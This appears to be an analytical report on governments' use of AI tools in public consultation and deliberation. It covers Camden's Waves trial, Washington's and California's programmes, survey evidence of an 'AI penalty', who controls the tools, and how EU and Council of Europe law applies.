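The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), written with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, reviews 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. The most common tools sort and summarise comments, translate, or use a chatbot to guide people through a process. Most governments have tried them in pilots or one-off projects, and local governments are ahead of national ones. The OECD found very little use of agents that act on their own, and it mentions AI representatives only as a future possibility.

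| Place | What the AI did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, 2021 | Shared out speaking time among 514 people deliberating online about pensions and healthcare | The deliberation ran for three days |
| Austria, 2022 | Mapped public reactions to a climate assembly's draft recommendations, using Polis | About 6,000 people took part |
| Cambridge, UK, 2024 | Analysed residents' comments on neighbourhood design and produced a report | Staff estimated that it halved the time for analysis |
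| Deschutes County, Oregon, 2024 | Transcribed and helped organise the discussions of a 30-person assembly on youth homelessness | 23 recommendations, with more than 77% approval |
| Scotland, 2025 | Found themes in responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures | Analysts worked faster, but the tool struggled to identify missing themes |

These results mostly concern effort and turnout rather than changes to policy, and many come from the organisers. Some of the forecasts also look unreliable. The British government expects Consult, the tool tested in Scotland, to save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year if every consultation uses it. That is £267 per hour saved, far more than an analyst's pay, so the estimate must include more than staff time.

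### Camden's trial

The London borough of Camden has published an unusually frank account of using Waves, a method that the think tank Demos and its partners designed with funding from Google.org. Waves alternates between collecting brief views from many people and holding longer discussions in a small panel. Camden was the first council to try it, and used it from September 2025 to March 2026 to ask residents about adult social care.

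Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes how each tool performed. In the first phase, more than 1,200 residents wrote what would matter most to them if they needed care, then rated a random selection of other people's answers. The survey software, Remesh, can predict how people would have rated the answers they didn't see. Camden decided not to use these predictions because it had technical questions it could not resolve with the supplier.

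In the second phase, 41 residents were paid to hear from experts and deliberate online. Organisers had chosen them by lot, but from a pool of nearly 800 people who had already volunteered for further involvement. The panel used PSi, which puts people in audio rooms and drops the least popular ideas after each round. PSi worked better for ranking ten broad priorities than for ranking 71 proposed actions. With so many actions, its formula shortened each discussion to ten minutes, and participants may never have discussed some of the actions. The council concluded that the ranking was premature and lacked rigour. Hardly anyone used KnowMore, a generative AI tool that answered questions from a set of approved documents.

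PSi was supposed to reduce the need for human facilitators. Demos found that 83% to 93% of participants felt able to share their ideas in sessions where groups largely ran themselves, but some groups sat in silence, and several people found even 10 to 15 minutes too long.

After another 550 residents had commented on the emerging findings, 30 of the 41 panellists returned for the last phase. By then Camden had dropped PSi and KnowMore and used only Zoom. Over 12 hours, the panel drafted what it expected of individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. Its members had agreed that 73% support would count as consensus, and each of the five sets of expectations got between 83% and 97% support. In the evaluation survey, 93% of respondents said the outcomes fairly reflected the discussion.

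Camden combined broad participation with careful deliberation, but AI contributed little to the final text. The council attributes the turnout to advertising, community groups and other outreach rather than to technology.

It is too early to say whether the trial changed any decisions. In *We Care* (2026), Camden Council asked its cabinet to note the findings and did not seek a formal decision on care policy. The council's record of the 6 July meeting shows that the cabinet also agreed to promote the findings nationally and recommended a debate in the full council. The findings will inform both a new care strategy, due for approval in 2027, and efforts to give residents clearer information about care.

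Even if the council's strategy matched the panel's wishes, that would be weak evidence that the panel had influenced it, because the council already does most of what residents suggested. The panel's influence will be clearest in how the council responds to the ideas that were new to it, such as further ways to reduce the cost of care.

### Washington and California

Washington, D.C., used Deliberation.io, a platform with AI tools, to consult residents about AI. It became the first US city to try the platform in July 2025, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which developed it with researchers at MIT. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, who proposed the four principles for AI on deliberation platforms, worked on the platform. Its tools can ask participants about their reasoning, set the order in which they see comments, display their preferences and draft a policy summary.

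More than 100 residents took part in the listening session, in facilitated groups and online. OCTO's *AI Public Listening Session* (2025), a presentation by the city's technology office, reports that they wanted a single place to reach every public service. It says their feedback "validates" a $4.5 million investment in the city's websites, but this does not show that the feedback changed the plan. The office promised to publish the results and use them to guide further spending.

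According to StateScoop, the platform doesn't check whether participants live in Washington, which the city's technology chief considers an advantage because he also wants to hear from commuters. Omitting the check is reasonable when officials are gathering ideas, but it would be a serious flaw if participants were dividing a budget.

California has made a stronger promise about using the results. In May 2026 its Engaged California programme opened an online discussion of AI's effects on work to every resident. The proposals with the most support included holding AI companies accountable for harm (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*). The governor ordered that state agencies "shall incorporate, to the extent practicable, the findings" (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026, *California wants to hear from you*). Residents can cite the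 order if an agency ignores them, although "practicable" gives the agency wide discretion.

### Do people accept AI in deliberation?

Camden's panellists had chosen to take part, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to what other residents think. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults chosen to reflect the German population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a deliberation, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. The researchers randomly attributed three to AI and three to humans. After each description, people said how interested they would be in joining such a deliberation and rated its likely quality.

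When AI did the task, interest was 0.30 points lower (about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected quality was 0.29 points lower (about 0.22 standard deviations). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an "AI penalty". Both differences are modest, but the one in interest is more than twice that associated with one point on their political interest scale.

The penalty also varied with people's attitudes to AI. For someone who rated AI's risks *x* points above the average, and was average in other respects, the estimated effect on interest was

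effect = −0.30 − 0.13*x*.

The penalty almost disappears (−0.04) at two points below the average and nearly doubles (−0.56) at two points above it. An AI-run deliberation might therefore attract too few people who worry about AI. This would be a particular problem for a session like Washington's, which was also about AI.

People were especially reluctant to have AI summarise contributions and organise arguments, two of the tasks governments most often give it. They were much less reluctant to have AI check facts, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch thought it less suited to that task.

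The survey, run in one country in February 2025, measured reactions to descriptions of the tasks. Respondents saw AI and human versions of different tasks one after another, which may have made them more conscious of the contrast. However, in the Habermas Machine experiments, people who read statements from both the machine and a human mediator preferred the machine's. Some people may dislike the idea of AI help but appreciate it once they try it, though a city must first persuade them to take part.

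Whether people accept a result also depends on how the process treats those who lose. To study this, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, randomly assigned 181 online workers to a spoken interview with an AI, a visual display of other people's views, both or neither. The display used AI to predict how far each interviewee supported a proposal, such as a $30 minimum wage, and let users hear recordings of the experiences behind those views.

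All the participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with those people. The study didn't compare AI with human organisers, so it can't show that the AI penalty has gone. It does suggest that AI can help people on the losing side accept a decision by letting them hear from those who disagreed with them.

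But legitimacy requires good reason to accept a result, and people can feel that a process was fair without having one. Participants voted before they saw the display, so it gave them no extra power over the decision they came to view more favourably. A council could use a similar display to win acceptance for a budget it had already fixed. Conversely, the night-shift nurse might distrust an accurate summary merely because an AI wrote it.

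### Who controls the process?

An organiser can influence the result without changing any votes, by choosing the question, the AI's instructions, the model and when discussion stops.

If the city tells a model to find common ground, the summary will probably play down disputes that another instruction would bring out. The choice of model also matters. Najera and colleagues found that different models can give different accounts of why people object to the same rule.

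Camden's trial shows how much stopping rules matter. PSi's formula determined how long residents could discuss each set of ideas, and the residents had not chosen it. The panel did set its own threshold for consensus, at 73%. If it had chosen 90%, any set of expectations with 83% support would have needed more work.

A private supplier may control several of these choices. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) warns about depending on proprietary systems, where one company controls the code, interfaces or formats. Camden could do without Remesh's predictions because it had other ways to analyse 2,235 suggestions. A city with 200,000 comments and no analysts might have to accept predictions it couldn't check. Its supplier could also raise the price or replace the model halfway through a consultation.

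Demos selected and managed the technologies to be tested, without Camden's involvement. This is understandable in a trial covering several councils. It would be harder to defend in a permanent system, because voters could remove the councillors but not the organisation that chose the software.

One remedy is to use open tools, as Washington did with Deliberation.io, whose code anyone can inspect and another city can adapt. But inspecting the code requires expertise, and people can learn little from it about a commercial language model the software relies on. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation with AI.

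Governments can build their own tools, as a British government team did with Consult. Consult is open-source, so no supplier can withdraw it. But public ownership creates its own conflict of interest, because a government that wants a road built would also control the software that summarises objections to it.

An independent auditor could test for that by running the same comments through other models and instructions to see whether the conclusions changed. For this to work, the city must keep complete records, and the auditor must not depend on the organiser for future work. Demos set up an AI ethics board to oversee the Waves technology. The board provides some scrutiny, but it is not the same as an audit commissioned by somebody else.

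Participants can oversee a process too. Before the trial, Camden held two workshops where residents saw several tools and suggested conditions for the council's use of AI. Residents are well placed to judge whether a question is loaded or a summary leaves out their reasons, but few could tell whether a prediction algorithm is sound.

These arrangements work best together. Auditors can examine open code, and participants can tell them where to look. A city could require all of this in its contract with a supplier, along with advance notice of any change to the model and the right to take its data elsewhere.

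### Which laws apply?

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets detailed duties on human oversight only for uses it classifies as high-risk. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

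The high-risk list covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It does not mention consultations or citizens' assemblies. The oversight duties therefore probably apply to an agent that campaigns for a budget before a referendum, but not to an AI mediator that drafts an advisory budget. An agent that only answers voters' questions is harder to classify. Holding a referendum to ratify the result of a deliberation could change the legal status of the tools people use beforehand.

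The Act originally scheduled these duties for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. For uses like these, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest. The date matters less for most deliberation tools than the fact that the list is narrow.

Other parts of the Act apply more widely. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban might cover extreme secret steering, but significant harm from a skewed budget discussion would be hard to prove. The Act's transparency rules, scheduled for August 2026, require that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. They also require a label on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone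 takes editorial responsibility. A city could therefore publish an AI-drafted group statement without a label if an official had checked it and the city took editorial responsibility.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024 that addresses deliberation more directly. Countries that join must seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The convention covers public authorities and private companies acting for them, so it could apply to a company running a deliberation for a city. But it binds only countries that have ratified it, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including three members of the Council of Europe. It also lets each country decide how to meet these aims, and sets no technical standard that residents could hold a particular tool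 to.

Data protection law may be more useful in practice. European rules give special protection to information that reveals political opinions, and many comments in a public deliberation reveal them. The EU's AI Act does not govern a British council's own consultation, but Camden assessed the project's effects on data protection and equality, as well as the risks of using AI.

A California bill, AB 2103, would set rules for the state's public deliberation programme, Engaged California. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill notes that the governor's administration created the programme without giving the legislature a role in choosing topics or funding. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2103* (2026) explains that the bill would put the programme into law from January 2027, involve legislators in choosing topics, and limit how outside funders can participate. Both houses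 passed a later version in August, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026). The European rules on AI largely do not cover who chooses the topics or who pays for the deliberation.

### What the guidance recommends

The OECD advises governments to set limits on AI, train their staff and involve citizens in shaping the technology. This includes disclosing when they use AI, offering low-tech ways to take part and considering open-source tools. The OECD also sees a risk in not using AI where it would help. This concern is reasonable in Britain, where a consultation with 30,000 responses typically occupies 25 analysts for three months, because comments have no influence if nobody has time to read them.

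Chwalisz and colleagues, who want participants to make sense of a discussion themselves, are more cautious. The disagreement is partly due to different purposes, since the OECD mainly aims to help elected governments understand what citizens think.

Both can be right about different stages. The thousands of people who respond to a consultation never meet, so they can't sort the responses together, and software may be the only affordable help. A panel of 30 can write its own conclusions, as Camden's did. The German survey gives organisers another reason to have people write the conclusions, because this was the kind of AI help that put respondents off.

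### What would show that a process deserved acceptance?

Before residents meet, a city could publish the budget its officials intend to adopt, along with the question, the AI's instructions, the model and the stopping rule. Afterwards, it would explain which recommendations it had accepted or rejected, and why. If the final budget was the same as the officials' draft, residents would not have changed it, even if they had enjoyed the process.

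A difference between the two budgets wouldn't prove that residents caused it, because tax revenue might have fallen. To separate the causes, the city could choose half of its budget lines at random for residents to deliberate on and leave the rest to officials. If the lines residents discussed moved further from the officials' draft than the other lines did, and in the direction residents recommended, the deliberation probably influenced the budget. The city would need to repeat this over several years, since a single budget has too few lines for a reliable comparison.

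Researchers should also find out who did not take part. They could offer a random half of the people invited a version without AI and see whether people who worry about AI are more likely to accept that version than the one with AI.

Finally, an independent auditor would publish the faults in each process, and researchers would ask residents whether they accepted the result, including those who lost and those who did not take part. Acceptance should be lower where the auditor found that the AI dropped a group's reasons or the city ignored its own rules than where the process was sound. If people accepted good and bad processes equally, even after reading about the faults, their approval would not show that a process deserved it.
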